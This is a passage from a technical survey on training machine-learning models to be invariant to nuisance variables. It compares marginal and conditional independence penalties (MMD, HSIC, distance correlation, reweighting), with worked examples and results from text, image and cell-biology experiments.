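The shop example satisfies the additivity condition because clear writing adds 40 points for both books and shoes. If clear writing mattered only to shoe buyers, its usefulness for prediction would depend on the share of shoes in the data, and an invariant predictor could not adjust to a different mix of products.

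The theorem compares invariant predictors only with each other. A predictor that uses features influenced by the nuisance may outperform all of them, as the swimming duck example showed.

### Experiments with matching and mismatched penalties

Veitch and colleagues tested these ideas by fine-tuning BERT, a 2018 language model, with either the marginal or the conditional MMD penalty at a range of strengths.

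In the first test, the researchers planted an artificial nuisance in Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. They flipped a coin to decide which of two meaningless suffixes to attach to common words such as "the". They then selected reviews so that the suffix and the rating, high or low, agreed only 30% of the time. The data are anti-causal, because reviewers write the text to explain their rating. After training, the researchers swapped the suffixes and measured how often the predicted label changed. The rate fell to 1.4% with the conditional penalty and to 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. A strong marginal penalty also made the predicted probabilities less sensitive to the suffix, but it made accuracy very low on data like the training data. The low accuracy is consistent with the bird calculation, which gives a minimum error of 20% for this strength of association.

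The researchers next used real sentiment as the nuisance, with the star rating as a proxy. In the causal task, the model predicted whether a review received many helpful votes. In the anti-causal task, it predicted whether the product was tagged "Clothing" (boots, for example, usually are not). The researchers again made label and sentiment agree in 30% of the training cases. To test the models, they replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa.

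The matching penalty made the predictions less sensitive to these changes in both tasks, but the marginal penalty made them more sensitive in the anti-causal task. This may be because, as in the bird calculation, a predictor that ignores the nuisance can satisfy marginal independence only by becoming useless.

The same models were then tested on data in which sentiment and label agreed more often than in training. The accuracy of ordinarily trained models dropped sharply, and in the causal task it was worse than chance once the agreement reached 80%. In each task, the penalty that matched the task gave the best accuracy under shift, but it somewhat reduced accuracy on data like the training data.

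The last test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "not" are much more common in the contradictions. The data are anti-causal because annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. Groups were defined by label and whether a negation word was present. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst group and lowered overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every input and its worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

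The effects are in the direction the theory predicts, but they come from one language model that is small by today's standards. In the causal task, the researchers also had to create the confounding artificially by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews.

### Demographic parity and equalised odds

If Z is a protected attribute, marginal independence between the predictions and Z is demographic parity. Conditional independence given the label is equalised odds, which requires people with the same label to have the same distribution of predictions in every group. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this means detecting the same share of ill patients in each group and wrongly flagging the same share of healthy ones.

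Counterfactual invariance also has a fairness counterpart, counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would be the same if, say, their sex had been different. By the first theorem, a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity or equalised odds, depending on how the data arose. Veitch and colleagues suggest that one could treat counterfactual fairness as the basic goal and derive the group criterion from it, but leave open whether this would be ethically sound.

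For anti-causal data, there is also an argument for equalised odds based on accuracy alone, made by Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*. The expected error of a predictor is

Σ_y P(y) Σ_z P(z | y) · R(z, y),

where R(z, y) is the error among cases with nuisance z and label y. The shift changes only P(z | y). Under equalised odds, R(z, y) is the same for every z, so changing these weights has no effect. The blurry-shape model, for example, is right 85% of the time in each of the four groups of photographs, and therefore 85% of the time both before and after the reversal.

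They also proved that the most accurate predictor with this stability satisfies equalised odds, and that it violates demographic parity whenever the label and attribute are associated. The second result generalises the bird calculation. Both results assume that the label affects the input only through features that a model can recover from the input, and that the attribute does not alter those features. Makar and D'Amour give electrocardiograms as an exception, because heart conditions look very different in children and adults.

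Makar and D'Amour tested this on chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, with sex as the nuisance variable. They sampled the training data so that 30% of patients had pneumonia, 90% of the ill patients were women and 90% of the healthy ones were men. A predictor that flags equal shares of men and women must be wrong about at least 25% of such patients, which is not much better than the 30% error rate from calling everyone healthy. A DenseNet-121 image network trained in the ordinary way performed best on data like the training data, but its performance deteriorated quickly as the link between sex and pneumonia changed. They found that the plain marginal penalty suppressed the association too much.

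### Deriving the requirement from the source of the link

Many data sets have several nuisance variables, and each may require a different kind of independence. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) presents a method for such cases. The user states how each nuisance is related to the label, and the method derives the corresponding independence and adds an MMD penalty for it. If the standard relationships do not fit, the user can supply a full causal graph instead.

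In their main graph, the useful features cause the label. They distinguish four relationships between nuisance and label and give examples from public data sets:

| Relationship | Independence to require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Either | Hospital, when detecting tumours in tissue slides |
| The label causes the nuisance | Conditional | Background in Waterbirds; negation words in MNLI |
| Confounding | Marginal | Region, when classifying land use in satellite images |
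| Selection | Conditional | – |

Waterbirds is in the second row because its makers chose each background according to the bird. Kaur and colleagues proved that a predictor must satisfy the independences that hold for the useful features, or its error will differ between some of the distributions that the graph allows. No single independence fits all four rows, so any method that always enforces the same one fails on some data. Kaur and colleagues suggest that this explains why, in some benchmarks, methods did well on one kind of shift and badly on another.

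The direction of causation still matters when using this table. Kaur and colleagues mention a medical data set in which patients who were lying down were more likely to be ill, and classify the link as confounding, which calls for marginal independence in their main graph. But if the illness causes what the scan shows, the data are anti-causal, and the theorem of Veitch and colleagues requires conditional independence. The anti-causal reading seems safer for a disease clearly visible in the scan, because the features that reveal it must then also be more common in patients lying down.

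Their clearest experiment used small NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories. The training data came from separate environments containing different toys, and the researchers made the lighting depend strongly on the category. In the test set, lighting and category were not associated. They trained a ResNet-18 with four versions of the penalty, which differed only in what each held fixed when comparing lighting conditions.

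| Training | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.5% |
| Marginal | 72.7% |
| Within each environment | 76.2% |
| Within each label | 79.7% |
| Within each label and environment | 85.4% |

The last version is the correct one for these data, because the toys' features vary between environments. All the incorrect versions still beat ordinary training, so a mismatched penalty need not be harmful at a well-chosen strength. But as the penalty strength λ increased, accuracy fell below 40% for the version that ignored the label, while it stayed about the same for the correct one.

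On Waterbirds, the evidence is less clear. The method of Kaur and colleagues, which uses conditional independence, reached 84.5% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training. Among older methods, a conditional MMD penalty did better than a marginal one (77.0% to 68.1%), but with adversarial training the marginal version did better (78.5% to 69.9%). A model with at least 78.5% accuracy in every group must predict "waterbird" far more often on water than on land in the training data, so it cannot have come close to marginal independence. The researchers chose the settings using validation data that resembled the test data, which probably favoured a weak penalty. The older conditional MMD penalty also imposed the same independence as the new method, so the 7.5-point gap between them must come from something else, perhaps from applying the penalty to the model's output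 scores instead of its representation.

### When nobody knows how the data arose

A statistical test can show whether the label and nuisance are associated. If they are not, either marginal or conditional independence is suitable. Kaur and colleagues also give tests that distinguish the other three relationships, but these require data from several environments, a record of every relevant nuisance, and the same relationship for all nuisances associated with the label. The useful features must also have the same distribution in each environment. If they don't, a person has to specify the relationship.

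A more ambitious approach is to learn the structure during training, as Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, propose. Their method requires independence from the environment E, such as the hospital a record came from, where the methods so far used a recorded nuisance Z. It considers three candidates:

- φ(X) ⊥ E | Y, for anti-causal data;
- φ(X) ⊥ E, for causal data in which a confounder affects the label directly;
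- Y ⊥ E | φ(X), for causal data in which a confounder affects the useful features. Here the environment gives no further information about the label once the representation is known.

For each candidate k, the program uses HSIC to measure the violation V_k, meaning how far the current representation is from satisfying it. The penalty is a smooth version of the smallest violation,

−(1/β) · log(e^(−βV₁) + e^(−βV₂) + e^(−βV₃)),

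which gives each candidate a weight proportional to e^(−βV_k). Suppose the violations are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.20. At β = 1 the weights are 36%, 33% and 30%, so all three candidates influence training. At β = 50 the first has 98% of the weight. Training starts with a low β and raises it, because early estimates of the violations are noisy. The idea is that a representation can satisfy the correct requirement and still predict well, whereas satisfying a wrong one means losing information about the label.

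Several assumptions take the place of a known structure:

- One of the three candidate structures generated the data. This excludes feedback between input and label, and environments that change their relationship directly.
- The environments differ in the distribution of the inputs, of the inputs given the label, and of the label given the inputs. Otherwise some candidates are untestable.
- No independence holds by coincidence, without a basis in the causal structure.
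- For the two conditional requirements, the variable held fixed shifts the other quantities up or down but does not change the shape of their random variation.

In practice, the method also needs at least three environments. In a simulation, it chose the correct structure in 89% of runs with three environments and 71.5% with two. With 5,000 simulated cases, it chose correctly at least 95% of the time for every structure. On five benchmarks built from published causal networks, it chose correctly in 75% to 95% of runs, although none of the benchmarks was anti-causal.

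Choosing the right requirement did not guarantee a good model. On a version of the coloured-digit test described earlier, the method identified the data as anti-causal in 92% of runs and reached 45.2% accuracy. That was better than the 27.2% from ordinary training but below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. CIRCE, an older method that always imposes the conditional requirement, which is correct here, got 10.3%, about what a model would score by following colour alone. Kaur and colleagues had reached 70.4% on a similar task by giving the program each digit's colour and the relationship between colour and label. Behnam and Wang chose λ using accuracy on the test environment, which a user normally could not do.

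They then applied the method to PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. It selected the anti-causal structure when the test set was paintings or sketches, and the third candidate when it was photographs or cartoons. A statistical test rejected all three candidates each time, so they describe the selected structure as the closest one rather than the true one. This warning is useful because someone who simply assumed a structure would not get it. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than with ordinary training when most of the network was frozen. The advantage disappeared (95.0% against 95.1%) in the one case where they trained the whole network, with photographs as the test set.

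The method also addresses a somewhat different problem from that of removing dependence on a recorded nuisance. Veitch and colleagues caution that an environment and a nuisance have different causal meanings, even when the same independence applies to both. For instance, a model that should ignore a review's sentiment may not need to ignore which website the review came from. A single training set, such as the bird photographs, has no environments to compare, so the choice has to rest on knowledge of how the photographs came about.

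## Measuring dependence with HSIC

HSIC can serve as the dependence measure D in the training objective for marginal independence, or for conditional independence if it is calculated separately within each label.

### Why covariance is not enough

Take two photographs on water (Z = 1) and two on land (Z = 0), with a representation that is a single number: φ = (−1, 1, 0, 0) and Z = (1, 1, 0, 0). This is a small version of the earlier example of dependence without correlation. The covariance is the average product of the two variables' deviations from their means. Here φ has mean 0 and Z has mean ½, so the covariance is

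¼ · [(−1)(½) + (1)(½) + (0)(−½) + (0)(−½)] = 0.

Squaring φ exposes the dependence, because φ² = (1, 1, 0, 0) is identical to Z and has a covariance of ¼ with it.

Other kinds of dependence may need other functions. *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (Greenfeld and Shalit, 2020) cites a general rule from 1959 that two variables A and B are independent if s(A) and t(B) have zero covariance for all bounded continuous functions s and t. Such functions can approximate arbitrarily closely a function that is 1 inside a chosen range and 0 outside it. So if all the covariances are zero, the probability that A falls in one range and B in another is the product of the two separate probabilities, which is the definition of independence.

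No program can try every function, but a kernel gives access to a very large class of them at once. Any kernel k(a, b) equals a sum of products f₀(a)f₀(b) + f₁(a)f₁(b) + … for some list of functions, called its features. The Gaussian kernel of width 1, k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), has infinitely many features on single numbers:

f_m(a) = e^(−a²/2) · a^m / √(m!), for m = 0, 1, 2, …

The same-or-different kernel on backgrounds has just two features. One is 1 on water and 0 on land, and the other is the reverse.

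HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between each feature of φ and each feature of Z. For the four photographs, a feature's covariance with Z is a quarter of the difference between its average on water and its average on land.

| Feature of φ | Average on water | Average on land | Squared covariance with Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₀ | 0.607 | 1 | 0.0097 |
| f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ | 0.429 | 0 | 0.0115 |
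| f₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f₄ | 0.124 | 0 | 0.0010 |

The later features add almost nothing, so the last column sums to about 0.022. The other feature of Z contributes the same amount, which gives HSIC ≈ 0.044. The dependence appears only in the even-numbered features, because −1 and 1 cancel in the odd-numbered ones, as they do in the ordinary covariance.

The covariances together make up the cross-covariance operator. HSIC is named after this operator's Hilbert-Schmidt norm, whose square is the sum of the squared covariances.

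### Computing it from similarities

A program never has to compute the features, because the sum of squares equals an expression that contains only kernels. Let (φ, Z) and (φ′, Z′) be two cases drawn independently from the data, k the kernel on representations and l the kernel on the nuisance. The population value, as given by Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, is

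HSIC = E[k(φ, φ′) · l(Z, Z′)] + E[k(φ, φ′)] · E[l(Z, Z′)] − 2 · E[E′[k(φ, φ′)] · E′[l(Z, Z′)]],

where E′ averages over the second case only. If φ and Z are independent, all three expectations equal the same product of averages, and the total is zero. For the four photographs, the terms are 0.3919 + 0.3476 − 0.6952 = 0.0443.

Sheng and Sriperumbudur (2019) describe another interpretation of the formula in *On Distance and Kernel Measures of Conditional Independence*. HSIC is the squared MMD between the actual distribution of pairs (φ, Z) and the distribution they would have if φ and Z were independent. Randomly shuffling the backgrounds among a large set of photographs would approximate the second distribution.

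For a batch of n cases, let K be the table of similarities between representations and L the table for the nuisance. The program combines them into the estimate

tr(KHLH) / n², where H = I − (1/n)·11ᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of ones and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Multiplying a matrix by H on both sides centres it, which means subtracting the row mean and the column mean from each entry and adding the mean of the whole matrix. The trace is then the sum of each entry in K times the matching entry in the centred L, taken over all pairs of cases. Centring K as well would not change the sum.

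For the four photographs, K is as follows.

| φ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| 0 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1 | 1 |

L contains 1 for pairs with the same background and 0 for the rest. Every row and column has mean ½, so centring changes the 1s to ½ and the 0s to −½. The similarities in K add up to 6.271 for pairs with the same background and 4.852 for pairs with different backgrounds. The estimate is therefore ½ · (6.271 − 4.852) / 16 = 0.044, as before.

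### Three versions of the estimate

Many papers divide by (n − 1)² instead of n². *Post-selection inference with HSIC-Lasso* (2020) presents this version alongside an unbiased one in an appendix, and notes that the (n − 1)² version has a bias of order 1/n. The bias arises partly because the tables compare each photograph with itself. These pairs are perfectly similar and share a background, which looks like dependence.

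Song, Smola and colleagues (2007), in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, derived the unbiased version. It sets the diagonals of both tables to zero, giving K̃ and L̃, and corrects the remaining terms:

1/(n(n − 3)) · [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2/(n − 2) · 1ᵀK̃L̃1].

The versions differ greatly on four photographs but hardly at all on 64 photographs that repeat the same pattern 16 times.

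| Estimate | 4 photographs | 64 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Divided by n² | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Divided by (n − 1)² | 0.079 | 0.046 |
| Unbiased | −0.026 | 0.044 |

An estimate that is right on average must sometimes fall below zero when the true value is zero or close to it, so the negative value is not a mistake. Four photographs are too few to show this dependence. If the photographs with values −1 and 0 had been on water and those with values 1 and 0 on land, the first estimate would have been 0.054, higher than for the original arrangement. The value 0.044 indicates dependence only if the four photographs represent a much larger set with the same pattern.

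Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues also calculated how large the estimate tr(KHLH)/n² is on average when there is no dependence at all. If every case has similarity 1 with itself, the average is approximately

(1/n) · (1 − a)(1 − b),

where a is the expected similarity of two independently drawn representations and b is the same for the nuisance. With the values of φ and Z in the example, a = 0.695 and b = 0.5, so a batch of 64 would give about 0.002 under independence, or 5% of the value under dependence. Because a depends on the encoder, this bias also slightly rewards making all the representations alike.

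Estimates from individual batches vary around these averages. Song and colleagues proved that, for kernels with values between 0 and 1, the unbiased estimate is within 8·√(log(2/δ)/n) of the population value with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound is of little use for a single batch, because at n = 64 and δ = 0.05 it is 1.9, which is more than HSIC can be with these kernels. The actual error is usually far smaller.

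### Which kernels detect every kind of dependence

A zero HSIC implies independence if both kernels are characteristic, meaning that two different distributions never have the same average features. *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) lists the Gaussian and Laplace kernels as characteristic at any width. The same-or-different kernel is characteristic for a nuisance with finitely many values, because its average features are the probabilities of each value.

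Earlier proofs required a condition on the product of the two kernels. *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* (Gretton, 2015) showed that each kernel only needs to be characteristic on its own variable. *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (Diz-Castro, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga, 2026) extended this result to much more general kinds of data, such as entire curves.

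The linear kernel, which multiplies two numbers or takes the inner product of two vectors, is not characteristic. Diz-Castro and colleagues proved that if one kernel is characteristic and the other is linear, HSIC is zero exactly when the average of the variable with the linear kernel does not depend on the other variable. With a linear kernel on φ, the four photographs have an HSIC of zero because φ averages 0 on both backgrounds. With linear kernels on both variables, HSIC is the sum of the squared entries of the ordinary covariance matrix. For a binary nuisance, the kernel on the representation matters most, because the share of photographs on water fixes the distribution of Z and so a linear kernel on Z loses no information.

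Because the kernel compares whole vectors, HSIC can also detect dependence that appears only when coordinates are considered together. For example, a network could encode the background in two coordinates that have the same sign on water and opposite signs on land, even though neither coordinate alone depends on the background. Song and colleagues tested a similar case, in which two of 22 variables jointly determined a label and the rest were noise. They removed variables step by step using HSIC with a Gaussian kernel, and found the right two even in small samples. Correlation, mutual information and a version of HSIC that scored each variable separately all failed.

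These guarantees assume unlimited data. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues tested pairs of vectors that were dependent but uncorrelated, using a Gaussian kernel and 128 to 2,048 samples. The dependence was easier to detect with more samples and harder to detect as they added noise dimensions, going from one dimension per vector to four. A neural network's representation often has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so an HSIC near zero on one batch is weak evidence of independence.

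### The link to MMD and the problem of small groups

Lopez and colleagues proved a link between HSIC and MMD. For a binary nuisance with a same-or-different kernel, this link takes a simple form that shows how the penalty depends on the groups' sizes.

Let p be the share of cases with Z = 1. For any feature f, let μ₁ and μ₀ be its averages in the groups with Z = 1 and Z = 0. Its overall average is pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀, so its covariance with Z is

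pμ₁ − p · (pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

MMD² is the sum of (μ₁ − μ₀)² over all the features of the kernel on φ. Squaring the covariances and adding them up therefore gives p²(1 − p)² · MMD². The kernel's other feature, which is 1 when Z = 0, has the same covariances with the opposite sign. The total is

HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)² · MMD².

In the four-photograph example, p = ½ and MMD² = 0.355, so HSIC is an eighth of 0.355, or 0.044.

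The factor in front shrinks quickly as one group becomes rare, from 0.125 when each group makes up half of the data to 0.0045 when one makes up 5%. At equal MMD, the HSIC penalty is therefore about 28 times weaker with the 5% group. For example, a hospital might take 5% of its X-rays with an old scanner. If the representation separates those X-rays from the rest as clearly as the bird representation separates water from land, a value of λ that works for the birds could have almost no effect on the X-rays.

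A group with share p_c of the data contributes p_c² times the squared MMD between that group and the whole data set to HSIC. If a hospital with 5% of the patients and another with 50% differ equally from the whole data set, the smaller one contributes one hundredth as much. A larger λ compensates for a small share when there are only two groups, but with more groups, one value of λ cannot correct for all their different shares.

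When the nuisance is binary, changing its kernel removes the effect of group size. Give each case the value ρ = 1/p if Z = 1 and ρ = −1/(1 − p) if Z = 0, and let l(Z, Z′) be the product of the two cases' values. The average of ρ is zero and its covariance with a feature is μ₁ − μ₀, so HSIC equals MMD² for any p. Song and colleagues used this kernel to connect HSIC with MMD, but with the number of cases in each group instead of the group's share. However, the estimate is noisy when one group is small. A batch of 64 contains about three cases from a 5% group, and this kernel gives those three as much total weight as the other 61.

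### Other measures of dependence

The size of HSIC is hard to interpret, since it depends on the kernels and the group sizes. Normalised HSIC, which *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) uses to check whether the coordinates of a representation are independent of one another, divides it by the dependence of each variable on itself:

nHSIC(φ, Z) = HSIC(φ, Z) / √(HSIC(φ, φ) · HSIC(Z, Z)).

The normalised value lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.38 for the four photographs. Although φ determines the background, the value is below 1 because reaching 1 requires the two centred similarity tables to be proportional. Normalising also reduces the effect of group size. For a binary nuisance, √HSIC(Z, Z) is 2p(1 − p), so dividing by it cancels one of the two factors of p(1 − p). If MMD and HSIC(φ, φ) are the same, the penalty for a 5% group is then about 5 times weaker than for a 50% group.

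Distance correlation uses distances between cases in place of similarities. Müller and Berens compute it by filling two tables, A and B, with the pairwise distances, centring both, and taking the square root of the average product of their entries. This gives the distance covariance, dCov, which they then normalise:

dCor(φ, Z) = dCov(φ, Z) / √(dCov(φ, φ) · dCov(Z, Z)).

It is 0.67 for the four photographs. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) showed that the square of distance covariance (dCov) is HSIC with the kernel k(a, b) = |a| + |b| − |a − b| on each variable. Distance correlation therefore also detects nonlinear dependence, and it has no kernel width to choose.

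Mutual information is one bit for the four photographs, the most it can be for a nuisance with two equally common values. The difficulty is estimating it from a batch. *Dual-Alignment Knowledge Retention for Continual Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) points out that the common nearest-neighbour estimate is not differentiable, so training cannot minimise it by following its gradient. The usual alternative is MINE, which trains a second network T to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones. For any T,

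I(φ; Z) ≥ E[T(φ, Z)] − log E[exp(T(φ, Z*))],

where Z* is a nuisance value from a randomly chosen case. Training adjusts T to make the right-hand side as large as possible and adjusts the encoder to make it small. A low value can therefore mean that little dependence remains or that T has not learned to find it. *Dual-Alignment Knowledge Retention* adds that MINE often makes training unstable.

It also takes longer. In *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024) updated the encoder on one batch and then only T on the next N − 1. They made N times as many passes through the data as for the other methods.

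Adversarial training, the method in the medical experiments described earlier, measures independence by how badly a second classifier predicts the nuisance. The encoder minimises

(error in predicting Y) − λ · (error in predicting Z),

while the second classifier minimises its own error in predicting Z. A gradient reversal layer combines the two tasks in one pass. It leaves the representation unchanged on the way forward and flips the sign of the second classifier's gradient on the way back, so the same step that improves the classifier makes the encoder harder to read. This method needs no table of pairs, but it only removes what the second classifier can use. A linear classifier trained on the four photographs by the usual cross-entropy loss does best by giving each one a 50% chance of being on water, because any slope that helps with φ = 1 hurts with φ = −1. A classifier with a hidden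 layer can identify all four backgrounds.

| Measure | Value for the four photographs | Dependence it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 0 | Any that leaves the averages equal | Very small |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernel on φ | 0.044 | None with unlimited data | Tables of all pairs |
| Normalised HSIC | 0.38 | None with unlimited data | Tables of all pairs |
| Distance correlation | 0.67 | None with unlimited data | Tables of all pairs |
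| Mutual information by MINE | At most 1 bit | Any that the second network does not learn | Many extra updates |
| Adversarial classifier | Linear: no better than chance; nonlinear: all correct | Any that the classifier cannot use | A second classifier, trained against the encoder |

MMD measures dependence only when it compares the right distributions. The penalties described so far use it to compare the representations of cases with different nuisance values. Müller and Berens instead apply it to the two parts of their split representation, which checks whether the parts have the same distribution, not whether they are independent. If the parts were exact copies of each other, they would be completely dependent, but the population MMD would be zero. Two independent parts with different averages would have a positive MMD.

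### The cost of computing HSIC

For a batch of n examples, each table has n² entries, so a batch of 64 needs 4,096 entries per table and a batch of 512 needs 262,144. Multiplying the matrices in tr(KHLH) directly would take on the order of n³ steps. Centring the tables and summing the products of their matching entries takes on the order of n² steps, so doubling the batch size quadruples the work.

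Computing HSIC adds little computation for image networks. A ResNet-50 representation has 2,048 numbers, so comparing all pairs in a batch of 64 takes about 8 million multiplications. The network itself needs about 4 billion for a single photograph of standard size. The quadratic growth in computation becomes a concern with very large batches or small networks.

Random features can make the cost linear in the batch size. Behnam and Wang use them in their method for learning the causal structure. For a Gaussian or similar kernel, the program draws D random frequencies ω₁, …, ω_D from a distribution that the kernel determines, and D random offsets b₁, …, b_D between 0 and 2π. It then replaces each representation x by the vector

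ψ(x) = √(2/D) · [cos(ω₁ᵀx + b₁), …, cos(ω_Dᵀx + b_D)].

The inner product of two such vectors approximates the kernel, and the approximation improves as D grows. HSIC is then approximately the sum of the squared covariances between these features and the corresponding features of the nuisance, as in the definition but with a finite list of features.

With D features on each side, this sum takes about n·D² steps. For a batch of 64 and D = 100, that is 640,000 steps, while the full tables need 4,096 products, so the shortcut can be slower for ordinary batches. A binary nuisance needs only two features, which reduces the total to 12,800 steps. With a fixed, finite list of features, HSIC is also no longer guaranteed to detect every kind of dependence.

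### When the condition changes only the variance

In the four photographs, φ has the same average on water and on land but a different spread. In *When Covariance Is Not Enough*, Traeuble, de Brouwer and colleagues (2026) studied how this kind of dependence affects a model of human cells.

Their model predicts how a cell's gene activity would look if the cell came from a different tissue. It splits its representation of the cell into two parts, one for named concepts, such as tissue and cell type, and one for everything else, including what is specific to the donor. To make a prediction, the model changes the tissue in the first part, keeps the second part and reconstructs the cell. For this to work, the second part should not depend on the tissue. The original version of the model penalised the covariance between the two parts.

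The researchers simulated 240,000 cells from 150 donors and kept 20 donors out of training. They made two versions of the data from the same random draws. In the first, moving to the ileum, the last section of the small intestine, shifted gene activity by the same amount in every donor. In the second, the move did not cause this shift in the 150 most active genes but tripled each donor's deviation in those genes. Because these deviations averaged zero across donors, tripling them multiplied the variance by nine without changing the mean.

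They scored each prediction by its squared MMD from the donor's real ileum cells, divided by the same distance for a pool of other donors' ileum cells. A score below 1 means the prediction is closer to the donor's real cells than the pooled cells are. The table gives the median scores for the donors kept out of training.

| Tissue changes | Penalty | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
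| Mean | Covariance | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Mean | Normalised HSIC | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Mean | Both | 0.03 | 0.24 | 2.02 |
| Variance | Covariance | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| Variance | Normalised HSIC | 1.09 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Variance | Both | 0.15 | 0.21 | 2.16 |

The covariance penalty worked well when the tissue changed the mean but failed at every strength when the tissue changed the variance. In the failed runs, the model moved the cells towards a generic ileum cell instead of the donor's own. Adding normalised HSIC fixed this at the two lower strengths. At λ = 5, the combined penalty failed on both versions of the data because the model changed the cells so much that they no longer resembled real ileum cells.

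Traeuble and colleagues recommend keeping the covariance term alongside normalised HSIC because covariance takes little compute and is less noisy to estimate, whereas the kernel term has to estimate all kinds of dependence from a batch of 512 cells. They also had to set a minimum for the denominator of normalised HSIC. The denominator approaches zero when all the cells in a batch get nearly the same concept values, and the gradient then grows without limit.

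They repeated the comparison on cells from people with inflammatory bowel disease. From a collection of 987,743 cells, they withheld all 4,100 ileum cells of one stem-cell type and predicted them from 6,342 rectal cells of the same type. The covariance penalty scored 0.95 at λ = 0.5 and 0.96 at λ = 10. These scores are below 1 only because the comparison here was with the closest existing group of cells, a pool of unedited cells from other parts of the bowel. The predictions were hardly closer to the target than that pool. With both penalties at λ = 10, the score was 0.41.

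The simulation isolates the cause well, because its two versions differ only in how the tissue acts. It gives less evidence about how often the problem occurs or how reliably normalised HSIC solves it. Each result comes from a single training run, and the real data cover one cell type in one group of patients. The study measures dependence between two learned parts of a representation and aims for accurate editing, so it does not test whether a classifier becomes more robust to a changing nuisance. The researchers did not report results for normalised HSIC alone on the real cells, so it is unclear whether the covariance term was needed there.

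## Penalising marginal dependence on reweighted data

A marginal penalty rules out a perfect bird detector only because bird and background are associated in the training data. Reweighting the photographs can remove that association, so that a perfect detector satisfies the penalty. Makar and colleagues used this idea in a method for anti-causal data with a binary label and a binary nuisance.

### The procedure

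1. Find the share of training cases with each combination of label y and nuisance z, and give every case the weight u(y, z) = P(y)P(z) / P(y, z).
2. Multiply each case's prediction error by its weight.
3. Compute the MMD between the two nuisance groups with the same weights, so that the similarity of two cases counts in proportion to the product of their weights.
4. Train φ and h to minimise the weighted error plus λ times the squared weighted MMD.

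In the bird example, each kind of bird and each background makes up half of the data, so the numerator is always 0.25.

| Photograph | Share of training data | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 45% | 0.56 | 25% |
| Waterbird on land | 5% | 5 | 25% |
| Landbird on water | 5% | 5 | 25% |
| Landbird on land | 45% | 0.56 | 25% |

After weighting, half the photographs on each background show waterbirds. A perfect detector therefore answers "waterbird" equally often on both, as marginal independence requires. The model that relies on the blurry shape also meets this requirement, since it now gives that answer for 50% of the photographs on each background instead of 78% on one and 22% on the other. The model that looks only at the background has a weighted accuracy of 50%, so minimising the weighted error no longer favours it.

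Makar and colleagues rely on the assumptions behind the earlier result on equalised odds, chiefly that the nuisance does not alter the features that reveal the label. In the weighted data, the kind of bird is independent of the background, so a model that has the bird's features gains nothing from the rest of the photograph. The most accurate predictor on the weighted data therefore uses only the bird. Its error also stays the same when only the link between bird and background changes, and no other predictor with this stability has a lower error.

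### What the weights cost

Half of the total weight falls on 100 of the 1,000 photographs, so whatever is peculiar to those 100 has a large influence on the model. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size,

(Σ uᵢ)² / Σ uᵢ²,

which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise average. Here it is 1,000² / 2,778 = 360, or 36% of the data. If a share m of the photographs has a matching background, the effective share is 4m(1 − m). It falls to 19% when 95% match and to 4% when 99% match. Makar and D'Amour warn that weights this uneven can make the penalty volatile too. A batch of 64 from the bird data contains about six photographs with mismatched backgrounds, and the weighted MMD depends heavily on them.

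The method needs every combination of bird and background to occur in training, a condition called overlap. If there are no waterbirds on land, P(y, z) is zero for that group and the weight is undefined. Every photograph on land would then show a landbird, so reweighting the other three groups could not make bird and background independent unless it discarded one kind of bird or one background. Makar and D'Amour add that the training data cannot determine how a model should behave on combinations that never occur in it.

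Having only a few examples is nearly as bad. If 2 of the 500 waterbirds were on land and 2 of the 500 landbirds on water, each of those four photographs would have a weight of 125. The model would have to learn what a waterbird on land looks like from two photographs.

### Why the penalty needs the weights

As shown earlier, requiring marginal independence on the unweighted data excludes the shape model, even though that model ignores the background. Makar and colleagues proved a general version of this result for linear models. When label and nuisance are associated, pushing the MMD below some positive threshold excludes the best stable predictor, so more invariance means less accuracy. On the reweighted data, the MMD can reach zero without excluding that predictor.

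Weighting alone would be enough with unlimited data, but with limited data it gives noisy results because so much depends on a few heavily weighted cases. The penalty is meant to reduce that noise.

### How a small MMD limits the damage

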